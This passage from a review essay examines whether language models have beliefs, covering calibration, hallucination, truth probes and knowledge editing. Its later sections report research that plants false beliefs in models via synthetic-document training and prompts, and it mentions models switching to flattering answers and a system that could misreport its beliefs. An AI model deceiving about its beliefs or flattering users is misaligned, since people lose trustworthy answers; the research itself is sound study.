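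The studies also set different standards. Smolin and Wilder let the probability at which a model starts accepting a bet vary from question to question. A model that gives a 40% chance of kidney disease but refuses a two-to-one bet on it counts as coherent, provided it refuses such bets below some higher probability and accepts them above it. Pal and colleagues would count each such refusal as a mistake. Both standards are reasonable, but Smolin and Wilder mainly test whether one belief lies behind a model's answers, while Pal and colleagues test whether the model acts correctly on the confidence they measured.

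Whether a model can reason before answering probably matters too. Smolin and Wilder's models reasoned before every answer, while one of Pal and colleagues' measures came from asking for a single letter, T or F. When Pal and colleagues had models state their confidence at the end of an answer, the models became more consistent about when to back down. For one measure of confidence, the improvement was nearly 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) also found that step-by-step reasoning makes the link between a model's beliefs and its choices more like that in people.

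The tests differ most in how much pressure they put on a model. A strong model can give 16 matching answers about a patient when each prompt is neutral, and still abandon an arithmetic fact after a long argument. These findings are compatible because they concern different things people expect of a belief. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* include drawing obvious conclusions and keeping to an answer when a user merely insists that it is wrong. Smolin and Wilder's strong models did well on something like the first condition, while Sokol and colleagues' models did badly on something like the second.

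### People are inconsistent too

Smolin and Wilder point out that people also decide differently when the same choice is worded differently, and that the probabilities they assign violate the rules of probability. If belief required perfect consistency, nobody would believe anything. It is more useful to compare models' inconsistency with people's on the same test, but few of these studies do so. Sokol and colleagues tested no humans, so nobody knows how many people would stop believing in the Moon landing under the same treatment. They predict that people would more often concede the argument but keep the belief.

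A fair comparison would also have to account for memory. Someone who has just put the chance of rain at 70% will remember this when offered a bet, and may choose the bet that makes her look consistent. Yamin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the model's probability and its decision in separate conversations, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit the other. A person tested in an equivalent way would have to forget the first question before hearing the second.

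### What successful prediction leaves open

Smolin and Wilder found that attributing a degree of belief to a model predicts decisions they had not yet looked at. For an interpretationist, this is close to direct evidence that strong models have beliefs, at least about patients, players and experiments. Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

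A simple kidney-risk calculator could pass the test perfectly. It takes a patient's age and medical history, computes a probability of, say, 0.4, and applies any threshold, bet or cost that a doctor enters, so one number determines all its answers. Yet hardly anyone would say that it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator is easier to predict from its formula than by attributing beliefs to it, and that it can't play Werewolf. The range of things a strong model handles is therefore an important part of the case for belief, and passing the test in one domain is weak evidence.

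Smolin and Wilder also inferred the number z from a statistical analysis of the model's answers, not from the network itself. Many different mechanisms could produce the same answers, including one that computes a probability afresh for every question. Yamin and colleagues similarly note that a model that passes their tests behaves like some decision-maker who truly holds the stated belief, but that a sophisticated system that deliberately misreported its beliefs could do the same. A representationalist would want to look inside the network, because on that view behaviour alone cannot settle whether a model has beliefs.

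## Whether word probabilities measure confidence in facts

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its decisions. It would be simpler to read its confidence from the probabilities the network produces for the next word at every step. But Shanahan's distinction between a distribution over words and a belief about the world suggests that a model can give "Burundi" a probability of 0.80 after "The country south of Rwanda is" without being 80% confident that Burundi is there. Researchers can test part of this distinction by checking whether a model's probabilities match how often its answers are true.

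### One answer in several phrasings

Suppose that a model, asked which country lies south of Rwanda, would give one of four answers with the following invented probabilities.

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Tanzania" | 0.30 |
| "Burundi" | 0.28 |
| "It's Burundi" | 0.24 |
| "Burundi lies south of Rwanda" | 0.18 |

A model's most probable string can be "Tanzania" even though the model would name Burundi 70% of the time, if that 70% is divided among three wordings of the same answer. Anything that resembles a credence about Burundi therefore has to be the sum of the probabilities of all the strings with that meaning.

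Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a test for unreliable answers on this idea. They sample about ten answers to a question, and a program groups together any two answers that each imply the other. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

H = −Σ P(m) × ln P(m)

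Here P(m) is the total probability of the answers with meaning m. The entropy is 0 if every answer means the same thing. For the table above, the entropy is 1.37 over the four strings and 0.61 over the two meanings. If all four strings had named Burundi, the entropy over strings would still be 1.37, but the entropy over meanings would be 0.

The method is meant to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over strings.

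Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement. The program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service was launched, although either would probably have satisfied the person asking. The method also misses errors that a model makes every time. If a model has wrongly learned that Tanzania is south of Rwanda, it will keep giving that answer, and its semantic entropy will be close to 0.

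### Keeling and Street's objections

Low semantic entropy shows that a model's answers agree, but not that the model is confident. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. They argue that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may give false results. Their example is the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

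The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask how confident it is, but software draws the reply at random from the model's probabilities, so a reply of 75% might have been 90%. Asking a hundred times and looking for the typical reply reduces this problem, but the result then depends on how the software samples.

The same is true of the second method, which counts how often a model repeats an answer. Suppose a model gives "Burundi" a probability of 0.8 and "Tanzania" 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. Setting the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio, so "Burundi" comes up 94% of the time. Setting it to 2 takes the square root, so the figure falls to 67%. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so presumably its credence is too. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1, with no unlikely tokens excluded, avoids this distortion because it reproduces the probabilities learned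 in training. But they still see no established reason why the spread of answers should reflect a credence.

The third method uses token probabilities directly, which requires a rule for converting them into credences in propositions. Suppose a model is asked whether Fincher directed the film, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, other words for yes 0.06, words for no 0.14, "probably" 0.15 and irrelevant words such as "triangle" 0.05. These figures give three different credences, depending on the rule.

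| Rule | Credence that Fincher directed it |
|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.60 |
| Add up all the words for yes | 0.66 |
| Divide that sum by the total for yes and no | 0.66 / 0.80 = 0.83 |

The first rule leaves out "sure" and "absolutely". The second gives credences for yes and no that add up to only 0.80. The third omits "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine a 15% chance of saying "probably" with a 66% chance of saying yes. Rewording the question would also change all the figures.

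These objections are good reasons not to treat any one of these numbers as the model's credence, but the numbers could still be informative. People's stated confidence also varies with the wording of a question and between occasions, and psychologists still learn from it.

### Why a bare model can be calibrated

The best reply to Keeling and Street is a proposed explanation of why the spread of a model's answers should carry information about the facts. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that calibration over the meanings of answers is a by-product of learning to predict text. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions for which its most probable answer has a probability of 70%.

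Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 0.7 and a single rival 0.3 on many questions, but the favourite is right only 60% of the time. Its average training penalty is then

0.6 × −ln 0.7 + 0.4 × −ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the favourite's probability to 0.6 would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement. However, the network must have some information about its likely answer before it produces the first token, because it has to adjust the probabilities from that point on. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but the rest of the explanation is partly conjecture.

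They tested it in over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, sampling 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the bare models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion weights or fewer. Calibration was similar whether they answered in a word or a sentence.

Models were often poorly calibrated in the two situations where the theory doesn't predict good calibration. The first was after post-training, which can reward something other than accurate probabilities. In one family of models, instruction tuning did little harm to calibration, but training on preferences made it much worse. The second was step-by-step reasoning about mathematics, where a model can't predict its answer before working through the problem.

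This supplies much of the reason that Keeling and Street found missing, at least for bare models, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are credences. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, while knowing nothing about that day's weather. The bare models did better than this, because their confidence varied between questions and matched their accuracy at different levels. But Shanahan thinks the word "belief" is most out of place for bare models.

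### Stated confidence, then and now

Earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested bare models on multiple-choice questions with lettered options and found that the largest were well calibrated (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). They did not expect this if the model could not see the options, because it would divide its probability among phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The predicted chance of success rose when the researchers added a relevant source to the prompt. Their post-trained models seemed miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature largely corrected this.

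Users of a chatbot normally see only the confidence it states in words, which is often too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one task, a model guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age. When the guess had to be within a year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their chance of success, based on life tables, was 9.6%. On this task as a whole, the confidence of models trained to reason was much closer to their success rate, averaging 53.5% against a success rate of 54.2%.

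ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence. The comparison with people is weak because there was only one volunteer, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

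More recent models still differ a lot in calibration. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Overconfidence was far greater on unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The researchers excluded 13 as unsuitable. The model's average estimate for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. This selection method probably made the overconfidence look worse, because choosing problems with high estimates favours those whose difficulty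 the model had underestimated.

Its estimates still helped to identify the easier problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the estimates to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed. Part of the problem may be how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside models whose stated confidence was too high.

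Poor calibration is not a good reason to deny that a system has beliefs, because overconfident people have beliefs too. A stated probability can also predict a model's decisions well, as Smolin and Wilder found, whether or not it matches the facts.

### When the likely words are false

The difference between probable words and true ones is clearest for popular misconceptions. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person. The researchers removed many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so its rate of false answers was higher on this test than it would be on questions in general.

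Larger models usually did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model produced "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck, presumably because it had learned better what people write about broken mirrors.

If 70% of the relevant texts say that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, a bare model that gives this answer a probability of 0.7 has described the texts accurately, but 0.7 would be an absurd degree of confidence in the claim itself. Calibration on trivia doesn't remove this problem, because texts about capitals and film directors are mostly right, so a model that matches the texts will also mostly match the facts. But GPT-3 had learned more than the false answer, since different prompts made the same model considerably more or less truthful.

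Current models do much better. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that they approach the human score on a 2025 version of the test, in which a model chooses between a true and a false answer. But it also reports that a simple classifier could tell the true answers from the false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, using six surface features such as length and the number of negative words. Negative words are a useful clue because the truth about a misconception is often that nothing happens. A high score is therefore only limited evidence that a model no longer repeats popular falsehoods. Choosing a true answer may also be easier than writing one.

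### Why models make things up

Models also generate false statements that nobody has ever written. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Its three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every training text were true.

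Their argument compares generating statements with classifying them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them from the training text and half random falsehoods. Any language model can serve as a classifier by labelling a statement valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. If the model often mislabels statements, it must also generate many false ones:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

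V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, and E is the smallest number of false ones. δ is the difference between the probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the probability the training text gives them. It is small if pretraining has gone well. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of the statements, the share of its answers that are false will be at least about 19.5% minus δ.

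Misclassification is hard to avoid for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from people's names. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a bare model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived an earlier version of this result.

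Kalai and colleagues deny that this makes false answers inevitable. A system with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and output "I don't know" for everything else. It would not imitate the training text well, but a chatbot doesn't need to imitate that text well.

They think that false answers survive post-training partly because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. Someone who is 30% confident then has an expected score of

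0.3 − 0.7 × penalty

| Target confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of guessing at 30% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 25% | 1/3 | 0.07 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | "I don't know" |

The paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but its own formula gives 3.

This part of the paper argues from incentives and doesn't report an experiment in which changing the scoring reduced false answers. The proposal also works only if a model has a usable estimate of its chances of being right. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates for the 87 conjectures implied an average gain of 0.23 points per attempt. But it would have lost an average of 0.79 points if each conjecture it failed to settle counted as a wrong answer.

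### What this means for indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater called everything a language model produces bullshit because they think the model is indifferent to truth. Kalai and colleagues' account suggests a narrower criticism. A test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one rewards truth, but it doesn't treat a false answer as worse than an admission of ignorance. A model trained to do well on such tests resembles a student who guesses in an exam but would still prefer to be right.

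Pretraining is different because it penalizes a model only for predicting the next token poorly, whether or not the text is true. Still, a bare model's answers agree with each other more often on questions it gets right. This is a kind of sensitivity to truth, though not the ability to check facts that Shanahan asks for. A model has no pattern to rely on for a birthday that never appeared in its training text, so it would have to look the date up.

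## What models' internal states show

Researchers can look for beliefs in a model's internal states as well as in its answers and word probabilities. Their findings bear on Shanahan's claim that a bare model's mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. A bare model can't check sentences against the world, but it might still have an internal state that differs between true and false sentences and affects its output.

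Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that such a state must meet to count as belief-like.

| Condition | What it requires | A state that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model ought to have true beliefs | One that marks "Burundi is south of Rwanda" as false half the time |
| Coherence | It is logically consistent, survives rewording and covers combined sentences | One that marks both that sentence and its negation as true |
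| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | One that works for countries but not for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | One that researchers can detect but that makes no difference to any answer |

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. If no state came close to meeting them, Herrmann and Levinstein would see little point in talking about models' beliefs. They accept that belief in general may not require internal representations, but they thought the behaviour of models in 2024 gave too little evidence to judge whether they had beliefs.

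### How a probe finds a signal for truth

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a model's internal activity. Researchers run many statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", through the model. At a chosen layer, they record the vector for the last token of each statement, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. They label each vector true or false and fit a list of weights w so that this formula matches the labels as well as possible:

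P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the recorded vector, and w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight in w. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, w is (2, −1). A statement with the vector (1.5, 0.5) gives w·h = 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. One with the vector (−0.5, 1) gives −2 and 0.12. Researchers call w a "truth direction" because moving a vector in that direction makes the probe more likely to label it true. The probe never receives the sentence itself, and researchers test it on statements they did not use to fit it.

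Probes easily meet the accuracy condition on simple facts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) got almost perfect results for facts about cities and countries from the fourth of Llama's 32 layers onwards.

However, a probe's high accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects truth. The training statements have to be settled and uncontroversial, so many other properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. For example, the data for Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probes included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann showed that these probes did not detect truth in general. When they added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even if the probes had trained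 on other negated sentences.

### Searching for consistency without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth signal without telling the probe which statements were true. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turn each question into two texts, such as "Is Burundi south of Rwanda? Yes" and the same question with "No". They then subtract the average vector of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives the first text a probability p₊ and the second p₋, and training minimises the average of

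(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could minimize the loss by assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything.

| p₊ for "Yes" | p₋ for "No" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same penalty although they give opposite answers, so the method can sort answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true. A more serious problem is that other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, could also belong to exactly one text in each pair and would fit the formula just as well. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes also performed poorly on negation, and they conclude that coherence alone is too weak a test.

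Later work by Poulis and colleagues shows that this failure of coherence on negated sentences came partly from probing too early in the network. They fitted probes to affirmative sentences at every layer and tested them on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes got the negated sentences almost exactly backwards, rating "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated sentences. The early layers seem mainly to represent whether the city and the country belong together, and the network processes "not" later.

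### True or commonly said

The true sentence about Burundi is also the one people usually write, so a probe that only detected common sentences would do well on it. To distinguish truth from probability, researchers need sentences that are true but unlikely. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used some, such as "Paris is not in Australia". This is true, but a text that mentions Paris is more likely to go on to mention France. Among negated sentences like this one, the true ones tended to be less probable than the false ones. A probe could still separate true from false, so the signal is not just a measure of how probable the text is.

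It could still track something like expert opinion. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that "being widely believed by experts" would fit most of the labels in these datasets as well as truth does. Testing popular misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, can separate truth from popularity but not from what reliable texts say. This may matter less than it seems, because someone who learned all her geography from good atlases still has beliefs about countries, even though those beliefs track what the atlases say.

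*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The signal that marks "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" as true therefore also marks "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. This signal is closer to "this is correct for the subject in question", which is also how people mark answers in a quiz about novels. It can't mean "this is how the real world is", which supports Shanahan's point about Frodo. A model that knew Frodo was fictional would need to represent his being fictional separately.

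### Whether one signal covers every subject

Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on the five kinds of truth were barely better than guessing at telling flattering answers from honest ones. To collect the flattering answers, they recorded a model's answer to a science question, asked again while adding that the user had a PhD in the field and favoured a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so some direction covers the whole range, even if training on one subject doesn't find it. The researchers also isolated directions that separate true from false in only one subject, and conclude that models have both general and specialised truth signals.

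Post-training seems to make the truth signal less uniform across different kinds of truth. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth ranked an honest answer above a flattering one 74% of the time before post-training and 62% of the time afterwards.

Probes have more trouble with harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which require the same kind of facts as "Munich is in Germany", plus counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities ranked true and false statements about five cities correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained on the longer lists. Arithmetic with several steps was also difficult. The models had between 2 and 9 billion weights and couldn't write out any working, so larger models that reason first might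 do better. The failure is also compatible with having beliefs about the cities, since someone who hasn't yet counted the German cities in a list has no belief about how many there are.

Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. The direction a probe finds therefore depends partly on the task the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since without it researchers wouldn't know where to look for a belief about a new subject. They accept that a model could track truth piecemeal and have beliefs in some sense, though no single state would represent them.

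### Othello-GPT

In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or describing the board. The network learned to produce legal moves. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. However, a probe can find information that a model never uses.

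Goldstein and Levinstein explain why recovering the board from a network's activations with a probe isn't enough to show that the network represents the board. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and worked out the board from that record. To rule this out, researchers change the activations so that a black square registers as white, then check whether the network's next moves are legal on the altered board. In Othello-GPT they were, which is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board.

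Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes work much better when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", so the concepts researchers first probed for weren't the ones the network used. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) then gave evidence that the network computes the board with many local rules. A typical rule would be that if a player has just placed a disc on one square and the next two are occupied, certain discs flip. No part of the network seems to apply the general rules of Othello to the whole board.

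A network can compute an internal state by shortcuts and still use it to guide behaviour, and people also form beliefs by rules of thumb. But local rules can conflict or fail in unusual positions. They weaken the case that the network's states are coherent more than the case that the network uses them, and they make high average accuracy a poor guide to accuracy in rare cases.

### Whether models use their truth signals

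Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar, hypothetical experiment on how a model represents truth. In it, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If researchers shifted the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommended the newspaper, that would show that the representation had been functioning as a belief.

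Most experiments so far are simpler. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's verdicts on whether statements were true or false by altering its activations along the truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that this kind of intervention reversed almost all the labels in every model tested except Qwen. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B along a learned direction for correctness had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 held-out questions. A random direction had no significant effect, and results were similar in five other models.

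The effects are much smaller when a model has to answer a factual question. Ying and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 8B gave to a correct answer and to a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specialised truth directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5% on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. A state that controls whether a model writes "true" or "false" may therefore have little effect on which facts it produces.

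Another explanation is that the researchers pushed the model's vectors in the wrong direction. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and both are on average 1 higher for true statements than for false ones, but the second also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. If the variances are 1 and 9, the best probe for telling true from false gives the second number a ninth of the weight of the first. But making a false statement's vector look like a true one requires adding 1 to both numbers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this pattern in real models. In 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept tested, steering worked best in directions closer to the plain difference between the averages. A weak effect from steering along a probe's direction is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use information about truth.

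Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards "unknown" on questions about little-known facts. Models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where they had been giving varying wrong answers, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had been repeating the same wrong answer. The steering rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model had given one in another attempt.

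The experiments show that Shanahan's claim is too strong if "sensitive to the truth" only requires a state that tracks truth and makes some difference to the output. Researchers have also found such states in models without post-training, so they can arise from predicting text. The experiments don't refute his claim if sensitivity requires checking statements against the world, since a probe detects what the network absorbed from its training and its prompt. Of the four conditions, accuracy and coherence are met well for simple facts in the middle layers, and uniformity is met partly. The evidence for the fourth, use, is clearest when the task is to judge a statement.

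### Familiar names and unstated facts

Some internal signals relate to whether the model has information about a subject. Ferrando and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, few of them active at once. Some features were active for films, cities or athletes the model could recall facts about, and others for unfamiliar or invented ones. Strengthening the "unknown" features made a chat model decline questions about famous people, and strengthening the "known" features made it invent facts about people who don't exist. The researchers had found these features in the model before its chat training, so that training apparently adapted an existing signal for declining questions.

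Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for "Michael Batkin", an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

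These signals meet the use condition, but they track familiarity rather than truth. If a model recognises a name but has little information about the person, the signal can stop it from declining to answer, so it makes something up. This helps explain why some false answers sound confident.

A model may also contain more information than it states. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) collected right and wrong answers to factual questions and measured how often a right answer outscored a wrong one. It scored the answers once with the model's output probabilities and once with a probe. Measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the output probabilities. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

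Information that never affects a model's answers is a poor candidate for a belief, but it might affect other tasks. A person who can't recall an actor's name may still recognize it in a list, and nobody would say she had no idea who he was. A fact that a model encodes but doesn't state is similar to the extent that the model picks the right answer when shown the options and its advice on related matters reflects the fact.

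### Editing one association

If models have beliefs, changing one should also change what depends on it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model stores an association. They ran a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and recorded the activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", which made "Paris" less likely. Finally, they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which made "Paris" more likely again. Activations in the middle layers at the last token of the tower's name had the largest effect.

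"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" treats part of a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. The vector for "Eiffel Tower" acts as the key, and what the layer adds to the computation acts as the value. A small change to the weights gives that key a new value, which makes "Rome" the likely continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is in". The edited model then places the tower in Rome in many different sentences.

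The edit often doesn't change answers to related questions because it alters only what the network retrieves for this key. A question about another subject, such as what visitors can see from the Champ de Mars, may still retrieve the old information. Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested for these ripple effects and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with AlphaEdit, a more recent method. They broke a detailed false story into single-sentence edits, but the models often adopted one aspect of the story without forming a coherent view of the rest, and making more edits didn't reliably help.

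Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would stop expecting to see it in Paris. An edited model that changes only its answers about the tower has acquired something more like a verbal habit. But the edit's limited effect doesn't show that the original association was also just a habit, since a surgeon who could alter a single memory in a person's brain might leave her just as confused.

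### Implanting a fact with documents

Training on synthetic documents produces deeper changes. Slocum and colleagues had a model write tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that presented a false claim as established fact, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, around 20 million tokens, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 false claims this way, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. The effect usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

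The researchers then tested whether models would apply the false facts in related tasks and maintain them when challenged. The model given the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the models, the researchers told them that their training had included something false, asked them to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly applied the implanted facts and maintained them. Models that had only read a convincing prompt also applied the facts in related tasks, but often gave them up when challenged. Letting a trained model reason for longer made little difference, and it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

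Training implanted blatant falsehoods less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, but they did the same for claims that a model had only read in a prompt. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate true from false. They added 20 subjects that they hadn't implanted, trained each probe on 59 of the 60, and tested it on the one left out. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the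 synthetic documents also differed from normal text in style and used more words for surprise.

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little effect on belief in the others, even though the models easily recognised the documents as unreliable when asked. This suggests that the training works mainly through repetition. Repetition influences people too, but a person who read such a warning 40,000 times would probably not come to believe the contents.

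Training a separate model for each false fact is slow. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a single model trained to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as showing belief only if it followed the fact without mentioning the fact's source. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the share of such answers rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The share was lower when a user objected, and models trained on documents about a single fact maintained their answers better.

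They also used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle layers into the words it would make more likely. When the original model had a false fact in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up strongly. In the trained model, they came up no more than for a true fact. These results are better evidence than the answers alone, because training can teach a model not to mention its source. Sutradhar and Roger warn that high scores after a further round of training are harder to trust, because that round rewarded the behaviour they were measuring.

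### A revised belief or a changed way of talking

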